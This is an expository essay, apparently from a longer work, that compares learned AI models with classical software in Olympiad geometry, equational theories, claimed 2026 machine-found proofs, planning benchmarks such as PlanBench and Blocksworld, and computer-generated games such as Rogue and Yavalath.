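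In *Wu's Method Boosts Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, the workshop version of their reply to AlphaGeometry, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues translated the problems by hand for a geometry program called JGEX. Wu's method solved fifteen of the 30 problems, fourteen in under five seconds each and the other in three minutes. The earlier test, in which it solved ten, allowed 48 hours per problem, so a shortage of computing time does not explain the lower count. JGEX could not express four of the problems, so fifteen may understate what the method can solve.

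The score of 21 counts every problem solved by either Wu's method or AlphaGeometry's engine running without its language model. Pairing Wu's method with the full AlphaGeometry gave 27, because Wu's method solved two of the five problems that AlphaGeometry had missed.

Sinha and colleagues describe the components behind the score of 21 as classic, but Trinh and colleagues had built the engine's algebraic part for AlphaGeometry and presented it as new. The combination learned nothing from data, so its score is good evidence that the task needed less learning than the headline suggested. But the combination was not available in 2023, so 15 is a better baseline for measuring what AlphaGeometry added to existing software, perhaps plus a few problems solved by the older rule-based engine.

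On the same 30 problems, the average silver medallist would have solved 22.9 and the average gold medallist 25.9. The system without learning scored slightly below the silver average, and AlphaGeometry scored slightly below the gold average. Only the two systems combined exceeded the gold average.

Defenders of AlphaGeometry can reply that Wu's method gives no readable proof. It outputs a long polynomial calculation, whereas AlphaGeometry's proofs proceed in steps like those in a textbook. A coach of the United States Olympiad team graded AlphaGeometry's solutions from two years of the contest and recommended full marks. Sinha and colleagues answer that unreadability alone is no reason to dismiss a method, since resembling human reasoning and being generally capable are different virtues. This seems right if the task is to find out whether a theorem is true. The objection about readability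 is stronger if the task is to do what an Olympiad contestant does, although contestants do submit coordinate proofs when the algebra is short enough to write down.

In December 2025, Duan and colleagues reported that one of AlphaGeometry's 25 published proofs was wrong, so by their count it had solved 24 problems. The ninth step of its solution to a 2020 problem assumed that three points lay on a line, which no earlier step had established. Duan and colleagues could point to the mistake because the proof was in a form that people can follow.

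### Adding points at random

Duan and colleagues also asked whether choosing the extra points required a learned model. They wrote a faster deduction engine, added points at random, and reran the engine up to 4,096 times per problem. This solved 25 of the 30 problems on a single machine with 64 processor cores and no neural network. AlphaGeometry had used a pool of 10,000 processors, as well as graphics chips for its language model.

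They then replaced random choice with a few hand-written preferences. Their program, HAGeo, draws the figure numerically and looks for coincidences, such as three lines that meet at one point or a midpoint that falls on an existing circle. It picks most of its extra points from these, and it solved 28 problems. Trinh and colleagues' hand-written rules had solved only 18, but those were fixed templates that did not look for coincidences in the particular figure.

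The 30 problems were also fairly easy by Olympiad standards, so Duan and colleagues collected 409 problems with human difficulty ratings. With roughly equal numbers of attempts, AlphaGeometry solved 177, adding random points solved 204, and HAGeo solved 263. On the 22 hardest problems, AlphaGeometry and random points solved none. HAGeo solved one, or two with four times as many attempts.

These comparisons are not entirely fair to AlphaGeometry. To fit it onto the same machine, Duan and colleagues made its search much narrower than in the original experiments. They also ran its language model with AlphaGeometry's own engine, which took 43 seconds on an average problem, while theirs took under two. Measuring how much better than chance the model's suggestions are would require connecting it to the faster engine. Still, AlphaGeometry's original result, though a first for machines, now looks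 less dependent on learning than it once seemed, because good conventional engineering matched it two years later without a learned model.

### AlphaGeometry2

By then Google DeepMind had built a second version of AlphaGeometry. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) reports that it solved all 30 of the original problems. On a wider set of 50, covering every Olympiad geometry problem from 2000 to 2024, it solved 42, compared with 27 for the first version and 40.9 for the average gold medallist.

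Much of the improvement came from parts that people wrote. A richer language let the system state 88% of the problems, up from 66%, and a rewritten engine ran over 300 times faster. But the engine alone solved only 16 of the 50 problems, so the language models and the search around them accounted for the other 26 solutions. The team also built new models on Google's Gemini, trained them on about 300 million synthetic theorems, and ran several searches at once that shared the facts they had proved.

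The search mattered about as much as the models did, because the models supplied good candidates but classical software had to try many of them. When a model could give only its most likely answer, the system solved two of the 26 problems that needed extra points. With 32 varied answers, it solved nine. The rest required a search that built further points on earlier ones.

Chervonyi and colleagues quote geometry experts who saw superhuman creativity in some of AlphaGeometry2's solutions. One example is its solution to the geometry problem from the 2024 Olympiad, which contestants would usually approach with trigonometry or complex numbers. AlphaGeometry2 added one point that created several pairs of similar triangles, finished within 30 seconds, and received all seven marks. HAGeo later solved the same problem within 20 seconds without a neural network, though perhaps by a different route.

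*AI for Mathematics* (2026), a survey, credits both programs with gold-medal performance. On the shared set of 30 problems, AlphaGeometry2 solves two more than the other program, but both solve 28 when AlphaGeometry2 is restricted to a single search like its predecessor's. The two-problem lead is much smaller than the lead AlphaGeometry seemed to have over Wu's method. However, olympiad geometry is a narrow field with an excellent set of deduction rules, and most of mathematics has nothing comparable.

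### Twenty-two million small questions

Ordinary provers were still the better tool in the Equational Theories Project. A magma is a set with any rule, written ◇, for combining two elements into one. A law is an equation that holds for all elements, such as the commutative law x ◇ y = y ◇ x. The project aimed to determine, for every ordered pair of two different laws among the 4,694 that use ◇ at most four times, whether the first implies the second. There were 22,028,942 such pairs.

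Many of these questions are easy. The law that x ◇ y has the same value for all x and y implies the commutative law, since x ◇ y must then equal y ◇ x. To show that one law does not imply another, it is enough to find one magma that satisfies the first but not the second. For example, a magma can have the elements 0 and 1, with ◇ giving 0 when both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. This operation is commutative, but (0 ◇ 0) ◇ 1 is 0 while 0 ◇ (0 ◇ 1) is 1, so the commutative law does not imply the associative law.

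*The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes how volunteers settled every question between September 2024 and April 2025. About 37% of the implications were true. Implications can be chained together, and each has a mirror image with the two inputs of ◇ swapped, so directly proving only 10,657 of them established more than eight million. Automated theorem provers found a complete set of these proofs very quickly. To refute the false implications, programs tried small multiplication tables by brute force or looked for rules of the form ax + by.

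These methods failed to refute perhaps two dozen false implications, and people had to invent a special construction for each. The hardest took several months, and its proof is just over 4,000 lines of Lean. Contributors had to submit everything in Lean, whether a person or a program had found it, so that nobody would have to check strangers' work on 22 million statements by hand.

Bolan and colleagues do not list learned models among the main techniques. Their paper's separate section on AI and machine learning takes up about two pages, compared with thirteen on proof automation. So classical software handled nearly all of the cases, people did the hardest ones, and learned models seem to have had a minor part. This is partly because of the limits of early 2025 models, and partly because a conventional prover could settle most of the true implications almost at once, which left little for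 a language model to improve on. A stronger model might have been useful on the last two dozen cases.

### The proofs of 2026

The results of autumn 2026 are different because no classical program had come close to them. The Riemann hypothesis states that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). This limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value. Classical programs had computed trillions of zeros and found each one on the line, but there are infinitely many, so such checks could never prove the hypothesis. Nobody had reduced the problem to a finite list of cases for a SAT solver either.

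The proof that Levent Alpöge found with Claude is about 17 million lines of Lean, accompanied by only a four-page note. A checker will accept a valid proof even if it proves the wrong statement, so the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) covers four points. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Mathlib, the community's shared library of formal mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code successfully. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly the theorem stated in Mathlib. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof.

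Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a further check of all 175,187 files, which found no errors and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Understanding the proof is taking longer. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide to it with the help of three AI systems, but the second draft still relies on thirteen statements that it does not fully prove. On 25 November, a version of the Lean proof with only 76,000 lines appeared, and it also passed Rubinstein's checks. The proof had shrunk more than two-hundredfold in five days, which suggests that much of its original length had little to do with the difficulty of the theorem. There is therefore a better hope of understanding it than the 200-terabyte proof from 2016.

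The other result concerns SAT itself. In 3-SAT formulas, every condition involves at most three variables, as in the colouring problem. Under the exponential time hypothesis, no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT formula with n variables in fewer than about 2^(δn) steps, for some constant δ > 0. Adding a fixed number of variables would then be enough to double the worst-case time, however large the formula. In October 2026 an AI from OpenAI refuted the hypothesis. Lance Fortnow's post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) records that the result came with a machine-checked Lean proof, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input.

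The larger the formula, the more variables must be added to double the new algorithm's running time. This may not make practical solvers faster, because the advantage may appear only on formulas far larger than anyone uses. SAT solvers are among the great successes of classical software, yet a learned model discovered something fundamental about the problem they solve.

### Who gets the credit when Lean does the checking?

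Lean is classical software, but its role in checking these proofs is a weak reason to call the discoveries partly classical. The Robbins proof also had a separate checker. McCune held that proofs found by programs are always questionable, so a second prover, Otter, rebuilt EQP's proof in full detail and a very simple program checked every step. Nobody credits that program with solving the Robbins problem, since it could not have proposed any of the steps and would have accepted the same proof from a mathematician such as Tarski.

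The hard part of proving a difficult theorem is choosing the steps, and people can check them themselves. In August 2026 Anthropic described an earlier result about the zeros of the zeta function, which Claude had found while trying and failing to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Two of the company's mathematicians examined the argument while Claude and another employee produced a Lean version. Claude would still have made the discovery if the argument had been checked only by the mathematicians or only in Lean.

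AlphaGeometry differs in this respect because its classical engine derives the steps of the proof, so credit for its proofs belongs to both the engine and the learned model.

Lean can do more than check a finished proof, which makes its role in the 2026 results harder to separate from that of the models. A model can submit a step, receive an error message and try again, and it is hard to see how anyone would write 17 million correct lines without such feedback. Lean users can also run small automated tools that fill in routine algebra and inequalities, so classical search may have found some of the steps. People helped too. Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis, much as McCune adjusted EQP's settings, until, in a phrase that Mowshowitz quotes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) describes two projects on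 the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Both relied on Lean, and one built on a programme that two other mathematicians had begun.

A learned model therefore did not prove the Riemann hypothesis unaided. But Lean has existed since 2013 (Simons Foundation, *From Trust to Verification*, 2026), and mathematicians had used it and its automated tools for years without getting close to a proof. They lacked a way to find the argument, and Claude found most of it.

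## Have language models caught up with classical planners?

Until about 2025, planning was one of the clearest cases of classical software beating language models. The best models now solve about as many hard planning tasks as the best general planners, but they use far more computing power. Whether that counts as catching up depends on which planning software the models are compared with, because the programs differ from one another as much as they differ from the models.

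### A three-block problem

Much of the research uses Blocksworld, a toy domain in which a robot hand rearranges blocks on a table. A planner receives the starting state as a list of facts, for example: block C is on block A, A and block B are on the table, nothing is on B or C, and the hand is empty. The goal is a shorter list. For a tower with A at the top and C at the bottom, it has two facts: A is on B, and B is on C.

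The hand has four actions. It can pick up a block from the table, put one down on the table, unstack one block from another, or stack one on another. Each action has preconditions and effects. To unstack C from A, the hand must be empty, C must be on A, and nothing may be on C. Afterwards the hand holds C and nothing is on A, while "C is on A" and "the hand is empty" are no longer true. Researchers write this in a standard language, PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), with one file for the rules of the domain and another for the particular task.

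This plan is valid:

| Action | State afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| (start) | C on A, B on the table |
| Unstack C from A | A and B on the table, C in the hand |
| Put C down | all three blocks on the table |
| Pick up B | A and C on the table, B in the hand |
| Stack B on C | B on C, A on the table |
| Pick up A | B on C, A in the hand |
| Stack A on B | A on B, B on C |

A program can easily check a plan by confirming that each action's preconditions hold when the action is taken and that the final state meets the goal. Finding the plan is harder because the order of actions matters. If the hand put A on B as soon as A was free, it would have to take A off again to move B onto C.

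### How Fast Downward searches

Fast Downward is a planning system written in C++ that accepts any domain described in PDDL. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) note in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* that the winners of every track of the 2023 International Planning Competition built on it. Fast Downward relies on a heuristic, a rule that estimates how many actions a state is from the goal. In greedy best-first search, the planner keeps a list of states it has reached but not explored. It takes the state with the lowest estimate, works out every state one action away, adds those to the list and repeats.

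A widely used heuristic called FF gets its estimate by solving an easier version of the task, in which actions add facts but never remove any. Five actions are enough for this version of the three-block task: unstack C, pick up A, stack A on B, pick up B, and stack B on C. The hand never has to put C down, because "the hand is empty" stays true throughout. The estimate is therefore five, one fewer than the real task needs.

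Of the two possible first moves, picking up B lowers the estimate to four and unstacking C leaves it at five, so the planner tries picking up B first. Stacking B on C then achieves half the goal but buries A under two blocks. The estimate is still four, and the only next move is to take B off again. That leads nowhere new, so the planner goes back and unstacks C, from which it can reach the goal. The detour takes almost no time here, but in a task with hundreds of blocks a misleading estimate can use up all the available time.

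LAMA, the version of Fast Downward that researchers most often compare with language models, combines FF with landmarks, which are facts that every plan must make true at some point, such as "nothing is on A" in this example. LAMA finds a first plan by greedy search, then uses any remaining time to look for better ones (Goebel and Zips, 2025, *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*).

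Old heuristics of this kind can be hard to beat. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) built a neural network to estimate the length of the shortest plan and compared it with a close relative of FF. On tasks small enough to solve by exhaustive search, the heuristic's estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.93 with the true length across three domains, compared with 0.40 for the network's.

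### PlanBench and the test of o1

PlanBench is a set of planning tests that researchers at Arizona State University released in 2022. Its best-known part has 600 Blocksworld tasks with three to five blocks, each requiring 2 to 16 actions. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that the best score by an ordinary language model as of September 2024 was 62.6%, from Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B. GPT-4 solved about a third.

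A "Mystery" version of the test disguises the names of the actions and facts but otherwise leaves the tasks unchanged. This makes no difference to a planner, which never uses the meaning of the names. No ordinary language model reached 5% on it, and GPT-4 solved only 10% even when the prompt explained how to translate the disguised names back. Valmeekam and colleagues took the gap as a sign that these models were retrieving something close to text they had seen before, a reasonable reading of such scores.

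They then tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, within a week of its release.

| 600 Blocksworld tasks | o1-preview solved | o1-preview's average time | Fast Downward solved | Fast Downward's average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary names | 97.8% | 40 seconds | 100% | 0.27 seconds |
| Mystery names | 52.8% | 83 seconds | 100% | 0.27 seconds |
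| Random strings as names | 37.3% | 111 seconds | 100% | 0.27 seconds |

The model cost about $42 per hundred tasks, while Fast Downward ran on a personal computer for almost nothing. A later paper from the same group, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* by Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), gives the planner's time as 0.12 seconds. It also adds a delivery domain called Logistics, where o1-preview solved 94% of tasks with ordinary names and 52% with random ones.

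o1-preview did much worse on larger tasks, solving 24% of 110 Blocksworld tasks with 6 to 20 blocks that required at least 20 actions. The researchers also changed the goals of 100 small tasks to make them impossible. The model recognised 27 as impossible and gave a full plan, necessarily wrong, for 54. A planner that searches every reachable state can prove that no plan exists.

Goebel and Zips found a similar gap in 2025 when they tested nine models on 93 tasks from five domains. OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in its "thinking" mode, did best, each solving 63.4% of the tasks. Fast Downward had ten minutes per task and solved all but two.

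### 360 new tasks

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) changed the evidence. It tested models on 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 competition, generated so that no model could have seen the answers in training. The tasks were far larger than PlanBench's, with up to 477 blocks and some plans of more than a thousand actions. Each model received the PDDL files, a list of common pitfalls and sample plans from two other domains, and had one attempt per task without tools. VAL, a standard validation program, checked every plan.

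The classical planners were LAMA and two winners from the 2023 competition, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu. Each planner had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. The last two columns of the table show the models' scores after the team replaced every name with a random string, a change that does not affect the planners.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | LAMA | DecStar | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5, random names | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names |
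| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocksworld | 28 | 26 | 29 | 21 | 34 | 12 | 31 |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 18 | 31 | 23 | 38 | 44 | 33 | 40 |
| Floortile (painting tiles) | 10 | 10 | 21 | 10 | 25 | 3 | 18 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 45 | 45 | 35 | 36 | 28 | 35 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 34 | 28 | 31 | 14 | 16 | 10 | 15 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 21 | 17 | 22 | 15 | 15 | 7 | 14 |
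| Spanner (tightening nuts) | 15 | 38 | 30 | 45 | 45 | 38 | 44 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 32 | 33 | 27 | 30 | 21 | 34 |
| Total out of 360 | 204 | 227 | 234 | 205 | 245 | 152 | 231 |

Successive GPT models improved quickly. GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 tasks. GPT-4.1 solved 20, but none when names in the tasks were replaced with random ones. GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA, a classical planner. One of GPT-5's valid plans, for a task about operating a lift, had 1,729 actions.

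Gemini solved 11 more tasks than Scorpion Maidu, a small lead for a single attempt at each task. Gemini also solved four more Transport tasks with random names than with meaningful ones. Random names are unlikely to help, so differences of that size in one domain are probably luck. Gemini was ahead of Scorpion Maidu in four domains and behind in the other four, and its overall lead came from Childsnack, where it solved 21 more tasks. Running all three planners on every task would have solved at least 253, the sum of the best planner's score in each domain. The models have therefore caught up with general planners on these tasks but have not clearly surpassed them.

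The scores with random names are the best evidence that Gemini was working plans out. Its written reasoning shows that, despite the random names, it regularly identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure, for example by noticing a grid on which something pushes boxes. But it never identified the other four domains, where it solved 134 tasks with random names and 141 with meaningful ones. Memory of familiar puzzles therefore can't account for much of its success on the tasks with random names in those four domains.

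Other models still depend heavily on names. As Debnath and colleagues gradually renamed the facts in Blocksworld tasks, the share of valid plans from the language model they tested fell from 67.5% to 40%. Their October 2026 paper also repeats an older finding that frontier models solve fewer than 3% of standard planning benchmarks. That can't be true of a model that solved 68% of Corrêa and colleagues' tasks.

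A July 2026 study of small open models may explain part of what weaker models lack. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues analysed answers to 1,040 questions and found two fairly separate abilities. Larger models, and models that reasoned for longer, were better at judging whether an action is possible and what it would change. They were hardly any better at judging which states are reachable or which facts are landmarks, the kind of thing LAMA is built to compute. The largest model had 27 billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold for frontier models.

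The planners ran on one processor core and typically finished within seconds when they succeeded. DeepSeek-R1, which solved only 157 of the tasks, needs over 1,000 GiB of graphics memory, more than 120 times the memory the planners were allowed. More time and memory would presumably have helped the planners too, though perhaps not by much, because the number of states tends to grow exponentially with task size.

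### Which classical software?

A short program can solve every Blocksworld task. It puts all the blocks on the table one at a time, then builds each goal tower from the bottom up. No block moves more than twice and each move takes two actions, so 477 blocks need at most 1,908 actions. If the program skips blocks that are already in their final positions, its plan is at most twice as long as the shortest one, because every other block has to move at least once.

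This program would have solved all 45 Blocksworld tasks almost instantly, whereas the best general planner solved 29 and Gemini solved 34. The program would be useless for running a lift, while Fast Downward can handle both problems, but without being given the trick for either, and its heuristics don't find one. The objection that classical software could already do what Gemini did in Blocksworld is therefore true of the short program but not of the general planners.

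Corrêa and colleagues found in Gemini's reasoning that it often used the same trick, planning to unstack everything and build from scratch. This strategy is well known, so the model probably did not invent it, but it still had to write out long lists of actions without a mistake.

In Spanner, an agent walks down a one-way corridor, collects spanners and tightens nuts at the far end, and each spanner works only once. This domain also has a simple strategy, since picking up the first few spanners, one for each nut, gives a shortest plan. Gemini and GPT-5 each solved all 45 tasks, while LAMA solved 15, probably because its FF heuristic doesn't account for spanners being used up. The heuristic is based on an easier version of the task in which one spanner is enough for every nut, so its estimates give the agent no reason to collect the others before walking past them.

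No comparable trick is known for Sokoban, where boxes can get permanently stuck, and all three planners beat Gemini there. But the lack of a simple strategy doesn't explain every case where planners did better. In Miconic, carrying passengers one at a time always works, yet Gemini missed nine tasks that every planner solved. Length may be the problem, since some of LAMA's plans in that domain have over 1,400 actions.

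All these results concern finding any valid plan. An optimal planner has to find a shortest plan, which means proving that no shorter plan exists, and unstacking everything doesn't help with that. Corrêa and colleagues did not test optimal planning, but they judge that classical planners still have a decisive advantage in it. A language model might well write a shortest plan, but its answer would come with no guarantee that the plan is as short as possible.

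### Apple's Tower of Hanoi test

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published a much more pessimistic result in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose difficulty could be increased step by step, including Blocksworld and the Tower of Hanoi. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a spare peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player must move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disk, and then move the n − 1 on top of it. The number of moves is therefore T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1, which equals 2ⁿ − 1. Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

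Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks. The models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and fell to about zero with more. As they approached the collapse, they also wrote less reasoning, although they were well under the length limit. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt, so that they only had to carry it out, did not help.

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, most of which Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote. The main objection was that the puzzles measured how much text a model could output. At about ten tokens (word fragments) per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows solutions for at most 12 or 13 disks, and models sometimes stopped early and wrote that the pattern continues. But a solution for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen conceded that most models failed well before reaching the limit.

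The chance of a mistake also grows with the length of the solution. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time will finish five disks 73% of the time, eight disks 8% of the time and ten disks almost never, so a steady error rate could look like a sudden collapse. Lawsen rejects this kind of argument as proof of a fundamental limit, because it assumes that models can't recognise their own limitations and adapt to them. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues report that the first mistake came at around move 40 with eight disks and within about the first 100 moves with ten. The output limit can't explain mistakes that early, but a model that gets 98% or 99% of moves right would make its first mistake at roughly those points. A steady error rate doesn't explain, however, why Claude was nearly perfect with five disks, or why it failed before move 50 with twelve disks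 after managing more than 100 moves with ten. Its error rate seems to have risen as the puzzle grew.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested the output-limit explanation directly by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. The model still struggled with about eight or more disks. When two copies of it took turns, they began to struggle at four disks, because they often went back and forth between positions without finishing.

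The same replication supports Lawsen on another puzzle, in which pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat. Apple had included impossible cases, with six or more pairs and a boat for three, and marked models as failing when they didn't solve them. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved a version with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves, but often failed with five pairs and a boat for three. Apple's team removed the impossible cases and pointed out that the models it tested had already failed with three pairs, where 11 moves are enough.

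The dispute over programs was harder to settle with data. Lawsen asked several models to write a function that prints the solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 32,767 moves. They did so with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues answered that the algorithm is probably in the training data, and that a student who integrates with software hasn't shown any understanding of calculus. They are right that reproducing a textbook program is weak evidence of an ability to plan, but writing out thousands of moves one by one is also a poor test, since even a person who understood the puzzle perfectly would make a mistake somewhere.

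These models can know a method and still fail to carry it out. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, a 2026 paper on a different reasoning task, describes two models that had already solved a step by writing and running a program. When they could still see the program but could no longer run it, their accuracy was below 1%. They clearly could not do the program's computation on their own. Whether the model should get credit for a score that depends on running the program is a separate question.

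The models Apple tested date from early 2025, and their collapse at a few hundred moves does not look like a permanent barrier. Without tools, GPT-5 wrote a correct plan for the lift puzzle that was longer than the 1,023-move solution to the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks. This shows that a language model can write out more than a thousand dependent steps correctly, but it doesn't show how GPT-5 would do on the Tower of Hanoi, which is a different puzzle.

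### Models that write the heuristic

A model can also write part of a planner and leave the search to classical software. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa and colleagues gave models a domain's PDDL file, two example tasks, heuristics for two other domains and some of the planner's code, and asked for a new heuristic as a Python function. Each model wrote 25 candidates per domain, and the team kept whichever solved the most training tasks. The planner built every plan from legal actions, so a bad heuristic could slow the search but not produce an invalid plan.

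The heuristic that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for Blocksworld adds one for each block in the wrong place, plus two for every block on top of it. In the three-block example, A should be on B and has C on top of it, so A adds three. With DeepSeek-R1's heuristics, Pyperplan, a teaching tool written in Python, solved 373 of 720 competition tasks in eight domains. With the FF heuristic, it solved 243. The best of six standard heuristics in Fast Downward solved 324, even though Fast Downward runs much faster than Pyperplan. A heuristic that other researchers had trained separately for each domain solved 371. The experiments cost about $7 in total in model fees.

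*Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, by Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026), tries to remove the search altogether. A language model writes a heuristic meant to let the planner always move to a state with a lower estimate, so that it never gets stuck. A checker looks for a state where this fails and shows it to the model, which then writes a new version.

In one Blocksworld case, block 1 sat on block 2, block 3 sat on block 4, and the goal was to swap the two upper blocks. Gemini 3.1 Pro's first heuristic gave this state a score of four. Lifting either upper block raised the score to five, because the heuristic counted the blocks as being in each other's way only after one was lifted, so the planner had no move that improved the score. The final version counts this obstruction from the start and gives the initial state a score of six, so lifting a block now counts as progress.

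Gemini needed an average of 3.4 attempts per domain. Its heuristics solved about 623 of 900 tasks across ten domains without backtracking. The planner got stuck in only one of 2,700 test runs, and the other failures were timeouts. FF solved 298 tasks with full greedy search, but this is a low baseline because it ran in the slow Python planner with a five-minute limit. Pereira and colleagues did not include LAMA or the competition winners.

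In the eight domains that the two studies share, Gemini 3.1 Pro's heuristics solved 69% of tasks, and the plans it wrote itself solved 68%. This comparison is rougher because the tasks weren't the same, although both sets came from the same range of sizes. The heuristics did better on long, repetitive jobs such as Miconic, where they solved every task, and worse in Childsnack and Spanner. They also cost far less, because the model only has to write one function per domain and an ordinary processor does the rest.

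These heuristics are awkward to classify because, once Gemini has written one, the planner runs without any learned model, and the code looks much like code an expert might write by hand. If someone uses that planner as the baseline for a later language model, the "existing software" in the comparison will partly be an earlier model's work.

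## When did computers first generate games?

Generated games are harder to evaluate than plans, because a program can check whether a plan reaches its goal but can't settle whether a game is worth playing. The phrase "an AI generated a game" can also mean any of four tasks: laying out a level, inventing rules, writing a playable program on request, or using a neural network to draw a game frame by frame while someone plays it. Computers could lay out levels by 1978 and invent rules by 1992. Older software could write games on request only in a narrow form. A neural network that draws each frame does the job of an ordinary game engine, but its method has no classical precedent.

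### Levels

Don Worth's Beneath Apple Manor, a 1978 dungeon game for the Apple II, was one of the first video games to generate its own levels. Two students, Michael Toy and Glenn Wichman, began the much more popular Rogue around 1980, apparently without knowing about Worth's game. Wichman recalls in *A Brief History of Rogue* (1997) that most adventure games of the time were identical on every play, so their creators always knew how to win. He and Toy wanted the program itself to "build the dungeon" and surprise even them.

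*How did Rogue Generate its Random Dungeons?*, from How to Make RPG, reconstructs the method from the source code. The program divides the screen into a three-by-three grid of cells and leaves up to three of them without a room. In each of the others it places a rectangle of random size at a random position. It then links one cell to a neighbour, and keeps joining connected cells to unconnected ones until it has reached all nine. Up to four extra links create loops in the level. Each corridor runs straight, then runs sideways until it lines up with its destination, and then continues in the original direction.

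This guarantees that a player can reach every room, but every level has six to nine rooms arranged on the same three-by-three grid. Wichman said in 2002 that the team had wanted freer layouts but couldn't work out how to produce them.

The 1984 space game Elite generated 2,048 star systems from three numbers. *How the system seeds are twisted to produce entire galaxies of stars* explains the arithmetic. The first system's numbers are 23,114, 584 and 46,931. The program drops the first number, keeps the other two and makes the sum of all three the new third number. That sum is 70,629, but the game's numbers wrap around to 0 after 65,535, so the new number is 5,093. Four such steps lead to the next system, and the program derives the system's name and other data from the numbers along the way. Unlike Rogue, Elite gives every player the same map.

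Neither program could change what a player was allowed to do, because people had fixed the rules in advance. A learned model may lay out levels better or more flexibly, but computers first did this about half a century earlier.

### How Ludi invented rules

Barney Pell's METAGAME generated new game rules in 1992. According to *GAVEL* (Todd, Piette and colleagues, 2024), it drew them at random from a grammar of chess-like games, using probabilities set by a designer. Random drawing does not identify which games are good. Pell wrote at the time that a program able to declare a game uninteresting would show a true sign of intelligence.

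Cameron Browne attempted to generate games by computer with Ludi, a program he wrote for his doctorate. *The Ludi System* (Browne, 2011) describes its parts: a language for defining games, a general game player, and modules that help plan moves, measure the quality of games and create new ones.

Ludi stores each game as a tree of nested terms. The tree for noughts and crosses has one branch for the players, one for a three-by-three board and one for the ending, in which three in a row wins. Browne entered 79 existing games by hand. To make a new game, Ludi combined the rules of two parents and altered the result at random. In *Brief Interview with Dr Cameron Browne* (Nathan, 2018), Browne said that this took milliseconds and that most of the offspring were malformed, so the program threw away many millions of them.

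Computer players then tested each valid game by playing against one another, which took from several minutes to hours per game. A filter rejected any game with a serious flaw. Browne (2012), in the slides *Evolutionary Game Design*, counts 1,389 valid games, 19 of them playable. The run took two weeks on three ordinary desktop computers.

Ludi scored the surviving games on criteria such as balance and unpredictability. Browne had defined 57 aesthetic criteria and compared the program's measurements of the source games with human players' scores for those games. Ludi therefore used some human data, as Deep Blue did, but people had written out nearly all of its method.

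### Yavalath

The best known of the 19 games is Yavalath, which Ludi produced in November 2007. Two players take turns placing pieces on a hexagonal board. Four in a row wins, but three in a row loses unless the same move also makes four.

Suppose White has pieces in the first, second and fourth cells of a line. White can win by filling the third cell, so Black must move there. If that move also completes a line of three black pieces in another direction, Black loses. Much of the skill lies in setting up these forced moves, although they are not described in the rules.

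The publisher Nestorgames began selling Yavalath in July 2009, in a twin pack with another Ludi game, Ndengrod. Browne called them the first fully computer-generated games to reach the market. By August 2011, users of the BoardGameGeek website had rated Yavalath 99th out of 4,365 abstract games, thirteen places above backgammon. Browne (2011) cautions in *Yavalath* that the game is far less popular than backgammon. The ranking reflects only the opinions of people who had tried Yavalath, who may have been unusually fond of such games.

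Yavalath also had a flaw. In 2011 the owner of Nestorgames showed that White can force a win by starting near the centre and building a small triangle. People had already guarded against a strong opening with a swap rule, which lets Black take over White's first move. An exhaustive search would need to look 13 moves ahead to find the win, far beyond Ludi's ability. If Ludi had found it, the filter would have rejected Yavalath as unfair, so the game passed partly because its test players were weak.

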